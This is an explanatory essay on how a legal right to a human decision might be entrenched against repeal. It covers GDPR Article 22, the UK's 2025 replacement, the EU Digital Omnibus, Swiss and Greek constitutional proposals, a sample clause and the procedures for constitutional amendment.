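# Entrenching a right to a human decision against repeal

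## What a right to a human decision is and why people want it locked in

A right to a human decision entitles someone to have a person make, or meaningfully reconsider, certain decisions about them. It is a response to the growing use of software by governments and businesses in the 2010s to decide, or nearly decide, who gets a loan, a job interview, a welfare payment or bail. The best-known version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. American courts have moved towards something similar. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a computer-generated risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community.

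In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq retold a case that shows why people want such a right. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost her federal housing assistance because of an automated background check, and the mistake came to light only because one person looked into the result. Huq also described a case in which people did worse than a machine. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. Residents had pressed for the change, and the people who then chose where to dig found far fewer bad pipes.

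A human decision is not always a better one, and Huq doubted that accuracy could justify a general right to it. He also considered people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, flaws in how a machine reaches its result, and harm to third parties, but concluded that none of these supports a general right. He preferred a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision." He thought the limits on machine decisions should depend on what prediction tools can technically do. He was writing about software that learns from past cases to sort large numbers of similar ones, which left out most of what happens in a trial. Software can do much more now, so limits based on its technical abilities rule out less than they did in 2020.

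### Where the person comes in

People are always involved in a machine decision at some point, since they choose the data and set the thresholds. Huq therefore thought that claims to a human decision depend on when a person is involved, not on whether one is.

If the agency must have a person decide, an official reads the file, and payments continue until she reaches a decision. If the agency only reviews cases afterwards, the computer stops the payment and an official checks the case later, whether or not the recipient asks. An appeal to a person also comes after the computer has stopped the payment, but the recipient has to start it, so it doesn't help those who are too ill to appeal or don't know they can. Finally, an official may click "approve" on a list the computer has drawn up, without the time or information to do anything else. This rubber stamp satisfies the letter of the rule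 and can look like a person's decision on paper, but it has no effect on the outcome.

Lawyers try to distinguish human decisions from solely automated ones by asking whether a human was meaningfully involved, which means that the reviewer had the authority, time and information to decide otherwise. Without that involvement, a decision is solely automated, no matter how many people handled it.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

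Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing". The right covers decisions with legal effects, such as the refusal of a benefit, and decisions with similarly significant effects, such as an online refusal of credit. It binds companies and many public bodies, but the GDPR does not cover criminal and security investigations, where separate rules apply.

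There are three exceptions. A controller (the law's word for whoever decides why and how to use the data) may fully automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises the automation must contain its own "suitable measures", which Article 22 does not list. The right is therefore at its weakest against the state, since a national parliament can create an exception by ordinary legislation. A solely automated decision may use sensitive data, such as health, religion or ethnic origin, only with the person's explicit consent or for a substantial public interest with a basis in law.

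Huq read Article 22 as an opt-out that a person would have to invoke. But in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU held that the article is a prohibition in principle, which a company can breach even if nobody has objected.

### How the UK replaced the rule

The UK had the same rule until 5 February 2026, when section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D. The change does not apply to decisions made before then. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes it as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

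The old prohibition still applies in two cases. Article 22B bars solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, unless the person has explicitly consented or the decision has a basis in contract or law and also meets a substantial public interest test. It also bars them where the decision-maker relies on Article 6(1)(ea), a new legal ground for using data. In all other cases, a controller may automate a decision if it tells the person about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Ministers may also define by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement.

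Under Article 22, a bank could leave a loan decision to software only if this was necessary for a contract, authorised by law or done with the customer's explicit consent. Under Article 22C, the bank no longer has to meet any of these conditions. A refused customer can still ask for a human being, as before, so the UK has kept the weaker form of the right, which is the right to appeal to a person after the decision.

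The rules for police and intelligence services, which Parliament rewrote in the same section, go further in places. Police forces need not inform the person or hear their objections if that would, for example, prejudice an investigation or national security, as long as someone reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The person affected may never hear about this review. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence the decision". The decision therefore falls outside the rule if an officer had that opportunity, even if they never used it.

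Parliament could do all this by ordinary majority because the UK had left the EU. As a member state, the UK could not have changed Article 22 alone, because EU regulations apply directly and take precedence over national statutes, so British courts would have set aside a conflicting Act. On leaving, Parliament copied the GDPR into domestic law with the same wording, but as legislation that a later Act could rewrite. The UK has no codified constitution that might have protected it. The 2016 referendum therefore led to the loss of this protection without anyone having to campaign against human decisions. A change of government did not protect the rule either. A Conservative government had drafted much the same replacement in a bill that lapsed with the 2024 election, and the Labour government that followed carried it into law.

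### The EU's attempt to loosen Article 22

A change much like Britain's has moved more slowly in the EU. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would rewrite parts of several data laws. The campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi) warned in *Beyond Simplification* that the proposal would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The Commission also wanted to relax the contract exception, so that a company could call automation "necessary" even where a person could have made the same decision. EDRi expected solely automated decisions to become the default in hiring, credit and access to services.

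The governments of the member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, first removed the change. EDRi welcomed a first compromise draft without it in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published on 17 March. The Council presidency then proposed a new text on Article 22, which it said several governments had asked for, in an explanatory note of 17 April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The text kept the "structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions", but it loosened the contract test through recital 38, part of the explanatory preamble that courts use to interpret a law. Under the recital, a bank would not have to show that only a machine could have taken the decision. The revised draft of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept the looser test in the recital. This approach weakens the right less visibly than the Commission's,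 because the prohibition stays in place while one of its exceptions grows.

In June the presidency withdrew the text from a meeting of ambassadors because too few governments backed it, according to *EU 'Digital Omnibus' talks delayed after latest draft lacks member-state support* (Tar, 2026), and Ireland, which held the next presidency, took it over. The ambassadors agreed a negotiating position on 21 October. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that the European Parliament should settle its own position in February 2027. Talks between the governments and the Parliament cannot start before then. The Parliament has more than 1,000 amendments to work through, and the privacy group noyb rated 248 of those from the conservative EPP group as weakening privacy, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask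 wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). In mid-November the changes were still only a proposal. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study which says the package would weaken the data protection rights of every worker in the EU.

As of early December 2026, Article 22 stands unchanged in the EU, partly because of the procedure for amending the GDPR. The Commission must first propose a text, which then needs the approval of a majority in the Parliament and of at least 55% of member states representing 65% of the population. Article 22's defenders may also have helped. EDRi credited civil society, academics and data protection authorities with the first retreat. As a campaign group, EDRi has reason to credit its own side, but the presidency's April note lends its account some support because it records that several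 governments recommended taking the data protection authorities' joint opinion further into account.

### What it means to entrench a rule

Entrenching a rule means making it hard to remove. There are two ways to do this, and they have different consequences.

Formal entrenchment makes a rule legally harder to change than an ordinary law. In a parliament of 100 members, 51 can repeal an ordinary statute. If the rule is in a constitution that requires two thirds for an amendment, repeal takes 67, and any 34 members can block it. Drafters can also require a referendum or a waiting period, make the clause unamendable, let judges strike down amendments, or write the rule into a treaty.

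A rule is functionally entrenched when it lasts because groups have the interest and power to defend it, whatever its legal rank. Public pensions are the standard example. In many countries, a bare majority could repeal the ordinary statutes that create them, but governments seldom try because millions of pensioners and future pensioners vote.

Either kind of entrenchment can exist without the other. Before Brexit, Article 22 was formally and firmly entrenched against the British Parliament, but two governments of different parties later set about replacing it so easily that it suggests few people with power cared enough to defend it. In the EU, the rule has an intermediate legal status because the GDPR is ordinary EU legislation, while the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which ranks with the treaties, protects personal data but does not mention human decisions. Huq deliberately left open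 whether a right to a human decision should be statutory, constitutional or treaty-based, since he was asking whether it should exist at all. That choice is the main question for anyone who fears a later government will repeal the right.

A reasonable objection to entrenching any rule is that it binds future majorities and protects mistakes along with good rules. If Flint had written human pipe inspection into a constitution, the city would have needed a constitutional amendment to return to its better tool. The objection is stronger where machines decide well and the technology is changing fast, as is true of many decisions that Article 22 covers. Advocates of entrenchment therefore need a reason that does not depend on people deciding better than machines.

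### The argument from leverage

One such reason is political. It concerns the people who take the decisions more than the people who receive them.

Rulers have always depended on ordinary people to work, pay taxes, serve as soldiers and comply with everyday rules. People can withhold this mass cooperation. A general strike, or an army that will not fire on a crowd, can force a government to bargain because it cannot run the country without the people who are refusing. If machines did most of the work, including much of the administration and policing, a strike would do rulers little harm. In the extreme case, the country would have a post-labour elite, a hypothetical ruling group whose income and security no longer depend on mass cooperation, and ordinary people would lose their oldest means of putting pressure on rulers.

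If the law reserves certain posts for human beings, however, the state still needs the agreement of the people who hold them. A judge has to sign the detention order, and an officer has to authorise the use of force. Each of them can refuse, and if enough of them do, the government cannot lawfully proceed. On this view, the right to a human decision preserves a small part of the leverage that workers once had, even if the humans decide no better than a machine. Rulers who found the refusals inconvenient would have a strong reason to repeal the rule, which is why its supporters want it locked in.

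The leverage argument requires more of the right than Article 22 was designed to provide. If the law requires a person to take the decision and officials refuse, nothing happens to the detainee or the claimant. If the law offers only a review or an appeal, the machine's decision takes effect and stands until someone reconsiders it, so a strike by the reviewers helps the government. By this measure, the British change of 2026 removed most of the rule's value, although customers could still appeal. A right that individuals can waive in return for a quicker answer will not preserve officials' jobs for long, so the argument also calls for a duty on the state that no individual can waive.

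A state that needs only a few thousand human deciders can also choose them for loyalty, which it could never do with a whole workforce. And the entrenchment has to hold against rulers who, by assumption, no longer need the public for much. If constitutions last because rulers face consequences for breaking them, somebody must still be able to impose those consequences, and the human deciders may be too few to do it alone.

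## Choosing the decisions to reserve for humans and wording the clause

Anyone who wants to entrench a right to a human decision should first have an answer to the case against it, which Huq made most fully. He considered only decisions in which the state hands out benefits or coerces individuals, partly because he thought the case for the right was strongest there, and he still rejected it.

### Huq's case against the right

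Huq thought that people who demand a human decision because they expect it to be more accurate are usually wrong, at least for tasks that either a person or a machine could do. He cited a study of domestic violence cases which estimated that switching from judges to machine forecasts could cut the share of repeat offenders among released defendants from 20% to 10%. He added that the law has never promised anyone a correct decision. Criminal courts accept that proof beyond reasonable doubt will sometimes convict an innocent person, so a defendant can only claim a procedure with a tolerable error rate. Huq took seriously the concern that a machine's errors may fall more heavily on one race or sex, but he noted that human errors can fall just as unevenly and that people tend to make more of them.

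People may also want to take part in the decision for its own sake. Huq doubted that this requires a human decision-maker. A welfare claimant may have to describe her failings to a hurried official who dislikes her, and a machine might spare her that. He suspected that the wish for a human was "little more than an aesthetic preference", which the next generation may not share.

Huq had more sympathy for the claim that people need a chance to give reasons because they have information the machine lacks, as Catherine Taylor did. But human review also introduces new mistakes. When probation officers overrode statistical risk scores, their predictions got worse. In 2005 the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which Huq treated as a very simple algorithm, and the differences between judges then almost doubled in some districts. The people who appeal are also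 not always the ones harmed by the machine's errors. Huq expected wealth, class and education to predict who appeals, and some of those who win will have been refused correctly. He preferred to repair the system's data, which would help everyone in Taylor's position at once.

Another justification is that the state owes each person a reasoned decision about them as an individual. Huq replied that the state often gives no reasons, for example when police stop someone in the street or the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal, whereas the people who design a machine build their reasons in beforehand. He conceded that population statistics, though they can support a prediction, are a poor basis for blaming someone for a past act, because a penalty that doesn't depend on what a person did will not deter anyone. But most government uses of machine learning were predictions, and a machine can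 also use evidence about the individual.

The remaining justification concerns wider harms, above all the power that these tools give governments and large companies. Huq shared this worry but did not think individuals could correct the imbalance by invoking their rights one by one. He concluded from half a century of criminal procedure rights in the United States that a state constrained by a right in one place finds another way to exert pressure.

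His alternative, the right to a well-calibrated machine decision, would let people challenge a system that relies on flawed data, performs below the industry norm or violates due process, privacy or equality. Auditors would test the whole system, whereas an appeal to a person would correct only one case. He would still keep machines out of moral judgments and matters where there is nothing measurable to predict. That limit moves as software improves, so it is a weak foundation for an entrenched clause.

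Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, agreed with Huq in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. He pointed out that many people choose the machine when they can. Customers who have used eBay's automated tool for settling disputes are more inclined to return than customers who never had a dispute, and claimants in some government systems wait years for a person to decide. He expects that people may one day demand a right to a machine decision. We can learn little about detention or eviction from eBay, though, because it has to keep customers who could leave, and a detainee has no such choice.

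In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Jeremias Adam-Prassl concludes more harshly that the right has failed on all counts, from accuracy to dignity. His remedy, which differs from Huq's, is for the law to foster human agency by involving people before, after and above the loop, as well as "in the loop", where a person approves individual results. This could mean giving people a say in whether an authority adopts a system, a way to contest its results and some control over the system as a whole.

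### A human post as a check on power

Huq and Coglianese compare people and machines by the quality of their decisions. The argument from leverage instead asks whether a government can act when the people it needs refuse. Accuracy still matters, because keeping people's ability to refuse as a check can mean accepting less accurate decisions.

Huq came close to this argument himself. Machines reduce the resources needed for each use of state power, so requiring a human decision helps restrain it. For example, he thought an army might be obliged to keep a person in control of an armed drone that could be fully automated, if doing so reduced its use of lethal force without seriously harming the war effort. He also saw why a liberal democracy might want "an institutional perch for revision and second-guessing of authority". But he objected that this perch could be elsewhere in the political system,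 and that an individual right is a poor way to secure it because it works only when individuals choose to use it.

The objection about individuals is sound, and a drafter can meet it by imposing a duty on the state that applies whether or not anyone complains. The objection that the check could be elsewhere is weaker, because parliaments and auditors supervise from a distance and usually after the event. A machine is also accurate only relative to the aim it is given. If a government sets out to detain the organisers of a strike, a better-calibrated system will find more of them. Huq's right would give the organisers a remedy only if a court found the aim itself unlawful, whereas an official can refuse to sign on the first day. Nobody can say how many would refuse, and officials have carried out many unjust orders, but the argument requires only enough refusals to slow a government down.

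Reserving a decision for humans can harm the people the right is supposed to protect if officials make more mistakes than software. Suppose an agency reviews 100,000 people who are all entitled to their benefits. If the software would wrongly cut off 3% of them and officials would wrongly cut off 5%, giving the decision to officials means that 2,000 more people wrongly lose their benefits.

A drafter can avoid this by requiring a person only for decisions against someone and letting software decide in their favour. The agency could then let the software block a cut that an official has approved. People would wrongly lose their benefits only if the official and the software made the same mistake, which could happen to at most 3,000 people and would probably happen to far fewer. But more people would keep benefits they should have lost. Huq was right that this kind of error has victims too,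 since the money might have gone to someone in need, and a wrongly released defendant may commit a violent crime.

The drawbacks of entrenching a right to a human decision are easiest to justify for decisions that a government could use to suppress its opponents, and hard to justify for tasks like inspecting water pipes.

### What existing texts would forbid

Lawmakers have written clauses of this kind for almost fifty years, but Huq found little sign that two early ones had any effect. A French law of 1978 barred courts and officials from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on automatic processing of data that described their personality. A European directive of 1995 required member states to create a right against solely automated decisions. Only one German ruling seems to have dealt with the 1995 right, and the court held that it did not cover credit scoring. In 2023 the EU's Court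 of Justice decided the opposite about SCHUFA under Article 22. A clause achieves little unless someone has a reason to sue and a court is willing to apply it.

Greece's proposal is the vaguest of the recent texts. In spring 2026 Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis proposed some thirty constitutional changes, which two successive parliaments must vote on. Under one of them, AI "shall serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society", with its risks mitigated and its advantages fully realised, according to the translation Newsday published. The clause would go into or next to Article 5, according to The Press Project.

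The sentence does not forbid any particular decision or give any official a duty. If a computer stopped a woman's benefit, she would have to persuade a judge that the system did not serve freedom or prosperity, and the government could reply that it was realising the advantages of AI, as the constitution required. Another change in the same package would let the government ask a special court to approve a bill before it became law, and the approval would bind all other courts. If both changes passed, a government could get an automation law approved before the law had harmed anyone.

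Konstantinos Komaitis, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, warned in To Vima that vague references to AI in the constitution would be merely symbolic. He called for enforceable duties, including a way to contest automated decisions, independent audits and human judgment in "life-altering decisions". A judge could apply these duties, but someone would still have to define which decisions are life-altering.

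In Switzerland, the idea of a right to "digital integrity" came from Alexis Roussel, a former president of the Swiss Pirate Party. Voters in Geneva (June 2023) and Neuchâtel (November 2024) added it to their cantonal constitutions, alongside physical and mental integrity. The Neuchâtel vote was 40,817 to 3,789, according to the Conseil d'État de Neuchâtel's *Arrêté promulguant un acte législatif* (2025). The clauses cover the right to be forgotten online, protection against misuse of data and "an offline life", which means that public services can never go fully digital (Swissinfo, *How Swiss federalism is helping the rise of a new digital right*).

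None of this guarantees a human decision. A claimant in Geneva can insist on handing in a paper form, but a clerk may then type it into the same software that decides everyone else's case. Courts will have to work out what else digital integrity means. Alexander Barclay, Geneva's delegate for digital policy, defended the broad wording to Swissinfo, saying technology changes too fast for a detailed definition. Such wording can outlast a technology, but it also leaves judges, and therefore the people who appoint them, to decide what the right covers.

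Zurich's initiative went further and demanded "a right not to be judged by a machine", one of six rights that the Kantonsrat Zürich's *Antrag der Kommission für Staat und Gemeinden* (2025) sets out. The initiative did not define "judged", which could cover speed cameras and multiple-choice exams as well as prison sentences. It was a general request, so the cantonal parliament would have had to draft the clause.

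The parliament recommended a counter-proposal under which a natural person, and not an algorithm alone, must "as a rule" take decisions that restrict fundamental rights. This text is much clearer about which decisions count and who must take them. But "as a rule" allows exceptions without naming them, and a person who approved the algorithm's output without reviewing it would arguably satisfy the rest. A claimant would also have to show first that losing a benefit restricted a fundamental right.

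The cantonal government opposed both texts. In the Kanton Zürich's *Kantonale Volksabstimmung* (2025), it called the initiative too open and the counter-proposal too weak, and warned that both raised hopes about private companies, which a canton has no power to regulate. It also expected limits on automation to add substantial costs, which it could not quantify.

On 30 November 2025, 74.61% of voters rejected the initiative and 55.63% rejected the counter-proposal (University of Fribourg, *Kantonale Volksabstimmungen vom 30. November 2025*, 2025). The government declared both rejections final on 17 December (Regierungsrat des Kantons Zürich, *Kantonale Volksabstimmung vom 30. November 2025, Feststellung der Rechtskraft der Ergebnisse*, 2025). Asked which text they would prefer if both passed, 72.06% chose the counter-proposal.

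Yuval Shany (2023), in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, found that new human rights have gained recognition through moral claims, analysis of the problem and broad political support. The Swiss votes are some of the few direct measures of support for a right to a human decision, and they are discouraging. Voters in Geneva and Neuchâtel approved their texts by over 90%, but neither text banned judgment by machine, and almost every party had backed them. In Zurich, the narrower text did much better than the broad one, but both also covered surveillance and offline services, so the results don't show what voters thought about human decisions alone.

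Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 that would prevent AI from replacing human decision-making in the writing of laws. She described it in NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). It would not give individuals a right to a human decision, since it concerns lawmakers and would go into the article on the legislature. Members could still use AI to research, compare and summarise laws. Unlike the Greek and Swiss texts, the amendment includes a consequence, since a law would be invalid if AI had replaced human judgment in making it.

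Krell did not explain who would establish this, or how. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that such a ban needs "a level of precision about what it is that can't be used by whom". That precision is hard to achieve because legislators already introduce bills that their staff or lobbyists have written. If a member who votes for a lobbyist's draft without reading it has made a human decision, it is hard to see why a member who does the same with a chatbot's draft has not. Opponents of a statute would have a reason to allege that a machine wrote it, and a court would have to reconstruct how each member made up their mind. Invalidating a statute is a severe remedy, so the breach that triggers it should be easy to prove.

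### A sample clause

A clause that avoids these faults could read as follows:

> 1. No public authority may do any of the following unless a public official has first decided that it should:
>
>    (a) detain a person or prolong their detention;
>
>    (b) order a person's eviction from their home, or carry it out;
>
>    (c) reduce, suspend, end or refuse to renew a public benefit that a person needs to live on.
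>
> 2. The official must be a human being with the authority, time and information to decide otherwise, and must sign the decision and give reasons for it. The official may consult a machine but need not follow it. No one may penalise an official for departing from a machine's advice.
>
> 3. A decision that breaches this article is void. Until an official lawfully decides otherwise, the authority must release the person, restore their home or an equivalent one, or pay the benefit with arrears. The authority must prove that it complied.
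>
> 4. The person affected, a relative, the ombudsman or any association that protects people in that position may sue. The claimant need not show that an official would have decided differently. No one may waive this article.
>
> 5. Authorities may use machines to decide in a person's favour. No law may create any other exception.

Decisions to detain people, evict them or cut off their subsistence are good candidates to reserve for humans, because they do immediate damage that a later appeal cannot fully undo and a government can use each of them to silence a critic. A judge can also tell whether someone has been detained more easily than whether a decision is "life-altering". Including the words "prolong" and "refuse to renew" in the clause prevents an agency from awarding benefits one month at a time and letting software decline the renewals.

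A government can get around a closed list by using powers the list omits. For instance, it could confine people with electronic tags and curfews instead of imprisoning them. The list also omits first applications for benefits, to limit the number of cases and the waiting times that Coglianese complained of, so software can still refuse a new claimant. The leverage argument gives an even stronger reason to include the use of lethal force, but that would need its own clause because people can't stop to sign a reasoned decision during a firefight.

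The clause binds only public authorities, so it does not cover decisions by a bank or an employer. It still affects many disputes between private parties. For example, a landlord normally needs a court order or a bailiff to remove a tenant, and a person would have to approve that step. The Zurich government's objection about private companies was based on the division of powers between the cantons and the federation, so a national constitution could bind them too.

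In the clause, the word "first" means that a person must decide before the harm occurs, as the argument from leverage requires. "Human being" prevents a later parliament from making software an official. Requiring a public official keeps the decision away from contractors, whose employer could lose government business if they refused too often. Where a constitution already requires a judge to approve detention, that stricter rule should remain.

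Unlike Krell's amendment, a clause that requires a signature and reasons makes a breach easy to prove when they are missing. But they are poor evidence that the official thought about the case, since software can now write fluent reasons for anyone to sign, so proving real review takes other tests. The ban on penalties protects an official who refuses, but a superior who wants to remove her can find another pretext.

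The clause should make any decision that breaks the rule void. If the only remedy were compensation, a rich government could break the rule and pay each time. A void decision has no legal force, so guards who hold a detainee under one are acting unlawfully and have their own reason to ask for an official's signature. The authority can still keep a dangerous prisoner in custody by having an official consider the file and decide again.

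Benefits are a harder case than detention. If an agency used software to stop 50,000 payments, it would owe arrears to all 50,000 people, including those who had no entitlement. Judges may interpret the clause narrowly to avoid that result. A drafter who feared this could let courts give the agency a few weeks to make the benefit decisions again, but should not allow any such delay for detention.

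The authority bears the burden of proof because it holds the records. Roussel similarly wanted digital integrity to "reverse the burden of proof" for people who cannot show in court how someone misused their data.

**Who may sue.** Huq expected the better-off to file most of the appeals, and people who are in a cell or newly homeless may not be able to file one. Relatives, an ombudsman and associations can act for them, and can also bring large numbers of similar cases that no single claimant would notice. Claimants should not have to show that an official would have decided differently, because they would usually lose when the machine is accurate, and the clause is meant to guarantee a human decision even then. The ban on waivers stops an agency from getting people to give up the right by ticking a consent box on a benefit form.

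Article 22 lets a national parliament authorise exceptions by ordinary law, and the words "as a rule" in Zurich's counter-proposal also left room for them. The sample clause has only one exception, which lets machines decide in a person's favour. People who should go free or keep their payments can still benefit from fast and accurate software, though a government could also automate the release of its own supporters. Because the clause allows no other exception, correcting a mistake in the list of reserved decisions or in the remedies would take a constitutional amendment, which is a good reason to keep the list short.

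## How hard to make amendment, and whether difficulty makes a clause last

Putting the sample clause into a constitution does little to protect it from repeal unless the constitution is hard to amend. Drafters have five common ways to make amendment harder.

| Tool | Example | Who can stop a repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Supermajority | Germany requires two thirds of each chamber | Just over a third of the members of either chamber |
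| Two successive parliaments | Denmark's parliament must pass the same bill before and after an election | Voters, by changing the majority at the election in between |
| Referendum | Australia requires a national majority and a majority in four of its six states | Voters nationally, or the voters of three states |
| Consent of regions | An amendment in the United States needs 38 of the 50 states | Any 13 states |
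| Waiting period | Greece allows no new revision until five years after the last | Nobody, but the government may lose office first |

A supermajority requirement constrains a government only if its party does not already hold enough seats to meet it. Where the electoral system favours the largest party, a little over half the votes can win two thirds of the seats. Requiring a second parliament to approve the repeal after an election lets opponents campaign against it, although few people choose a government because of a single constitutional clause.

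A referendum requirement can make a constitution very hard to amend. Australians have approved only 8 of the 45 amendments put to them since federation in 1901, and none since 1977. Some countries also require a minimum share of the whole electorate to vote yes. In Denmark in 1939, about 92% of voters supported a new constitution, but it failed because they made up 44.5% of the electorate and the rule required 45%.

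A government can still win a referendum by tying an unpopular change to a popular one. In 2020 Russian voters had a single yes-or-no choice on a package that promised regular pension increases and also allowed Vladimir Putin to run for president again. A drafter can prevent this by requiring that any bill to amend the clause deal with nothing else.

### Protecting the amendment rule itself

If a constitution requires a referendum to repeal the right to a human decision, but parliament can change that requirement by ordinary majority, a government could remove the requirement and then repeal the right without a referendum. In 2010 Hungary's governing party did much the same, using its two-thirds majority to remove a rule requiring a four-fifths majority to set the procedure for writing a new constitution.

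The Australian state of New South Wales closed this gap in 1929. Its conservative government feared that the Labor Party would abolish the Legislative Council, the upper house of the state parliament, so it added section 7A to the state constitution. Under that section, a bill to abolish the Council or to repeal section 7A itself could not go to the Governor for royal assent, the last step in making a law, until voters had approved it.

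Labor won the 1930 election, and both houses then passed two bills without a referendum, one to repeal section 7A and the other to abolish the Council. Members of the Council sued, and in December 1930 the state's Supreme Court barred the government from presenting either bill for assent. In *Attorney-General for the State of New South Wales v. Trethowan* (1931), the High Court of Australia upheld that decision by three judges to two. The Privy Council in London rejected Labor's last appeal in *Attorney-General (N.S.W.) v. Trethowan* (1932).

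The referendum requirement made a difference in New South Wales. When the state asked its voters in 1961 whether to abolish the upper house, about 58% said no, and the house still exists. In neighbouring Queensland, a simple majority in each house was enough, as a *Case Comment* in the McGill Law Journal notes. Queensland's parliament abolished its upper house in 1922, five years after voters had rejected the idea in a referendum.

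But *Trethowan* is weak support for entrenching other kinds of law. The state parliament had to obey section 7A because a higher law, a British statute of 1865, let colonial legislatures change their constitutions only in the "manner and form" that existing law required. The legal scholar Loveland calls the Privy Council's judgment, which has three pages of reasoning, "distinctly superficial", and it did not settle whether such a requirement binds a parliament with no higher law above it. The Australia Act 1986, which now governs the states, makes these requirements binding only for laws about the constitution, powers or procedure of the state parliament. A law that reserves benefit decisions for officials is not about any of these, so a referendum requirement attached to it would probably not bind a later parliament.

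### Why a supermajority rule in a statute may not hold

If there is no higher law, 51 members of a 100-member parliament might pass a statute that requires at least 67 votes to repeal. If 51 members of the next parliament vote to repeal it anyway, a court has to choose between two statutes of equal rank, and courts usually apply the later one.

Britain's Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 required two thirds of all members of the House of Commons to vote for an early election. In October 2019 Boris Johnson's government failed to get those votes. It then introduced a short bill setting an election date, which needed only an ordinary majority and became law within days. A chamber's internal rules can be just as easy to get around. In 2013 the US Senate required 60 votes to end debate on a nomination and even more to end debate on a change to its rules. A majority of 52 senators reinterpreted the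 rule so that a simple majority could end debate on most nominations.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002) that American courts should let a legislature bind its successors. Legislatures already do this when they borrow money, sign long contracts or sell public land, which are often harder to undo than a statute. They added that entrenchment would make a legislature's promises more credible. John Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky replied in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (2003) that this would let a temporary majority protect its policies without amending the constitution.

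John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport took an intermediate position in *Symmetric Entrenchment* (2003). They would let a legislature require a supermajority for repeal only if the same supermajority had passed the law. This avoids the unfairness of a bare majority preventing a later bare majority from repealing its law. It would also have ruled out section 7A, which required a referendum for repeal although voters had never approved it. Anyone entrenching a right to a human decision would do well to follow this principle, because a government seeking repeal would find it harder to call the entrenchment a trick. The drawback is that enacting the right becomes as hard as repealing it.

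American courts have not adopted Posner and Vermeule's view. A supermajority requirement in an ordinary statute may embarrass a government that ignores it, but no one can count on a court to enforce it.

### Greece's two parliaments

Amending Greece's constitution requires a supermajority, the approval of two successive parliaments and a waiting period. Under Article 110, as translated in the Constitute Project's *Greece's Constitution of 1975 with Amendments through 2019*, at least 50 of the 300 members must propose a revision. Parliament then votes twice, at least a month apart, on which provisions need revising. After the next election, the new parliament decides how to revise them. The revision needs a three-fifths majority of 180 votes in one of the two parliaments and 151 votes in the other. Enikos' *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026) explains that Greeks call this the "crosswise" majority.

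Prime Minister Mitsotakis's party, New Democracy, submitted its package in June 2026, and parliament voted on it in July and again on 16 September. In the second ballot, support for the 33 proposals ranged from 158 to 161 votes, short of 180, according to Ethnos' *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026). The AI clause, a new Article 5B, got 161 votes in favour and 95 against, while 37 members voted "present", a form of abstention. The July result was almost the same, according to Skai.gr's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026). The next parliament can therefore adopt the clause only with 180 votes.

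Enikos reports that no opposition party voted for any provision in committee, because they wanted the next parliament to have to find a consensus. The socialist party PASOK pointed to the 2019 revision, when the outgoing parliament gave several provisions 180 votes. New Democracy then won that year's election and wrote the final text with its own majority, including a new way of electing the president.

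Supporters of the right to a human decision could make the same mistake. If 180 members voted to open the article in order to strengthen it, a government elected afterwards could weaken it with 151 votes, because under Article 110 the first parliament chooses which provisions to revise and the second chooses the wording. A safer procedure would require both parliaments to pass the same text, as Denmark does.

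If the 37 members who voted "present" on Article 5B had supported it, the total would have reached 198, enough to carry it. Skai.gr describes these abstentions as a refusal to take a position yet, and Enikos lists safeguards on AI among the subjects on which the parties might agree. But Grigoriadis (2026), in *Greece's Constitutional Amendment Proposal*, expected little opposition support for a package that seemed partly meant to distract from corruption scandals. The next election must take place by July 2027, and in September Mitsotakis ruled out an early one, according to The Straits Times' *Greek PM rules out snap elections after unveiling tax cuts, wage hikes* (2026).

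The next parliament could use the delay to replace the vague sentence about freedom and prosperity with duties that a court can enforce. If it adopts the vague version in late 2027, the five-year rule will prevent any correction until late 2032.

Evripidis Stylianidis, who leads the revision for the government, expects Greece's proposed Article 5B to be a long-term guardrail on the use of AI, according to The Star's *Greece, birthplace of democracy, seeks to put humanity ahead of AI* (2026). It would be a fairly strong one, because a hostile government would have to wait five years, win a vote in one parliament, get through an election and win again in the next, with 180 votes in one of the two. It could not first lower that threshold by ordinary law, because Article 110, which sets the procedure, is part of the constitution and can be changed only by the same procedure. None of the changes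 described in Greek Reporter's *Greece Sets Out 30 Major Constitutional Reform Proposals* (2026) would alter Article 110. Greece has nonetheless completed four revisions since 1975, about one every eleven years, so the procedure slows change but does not prevent it. Article 110 also prohibits amending a few provisions, but Article 5B would not be one of them.

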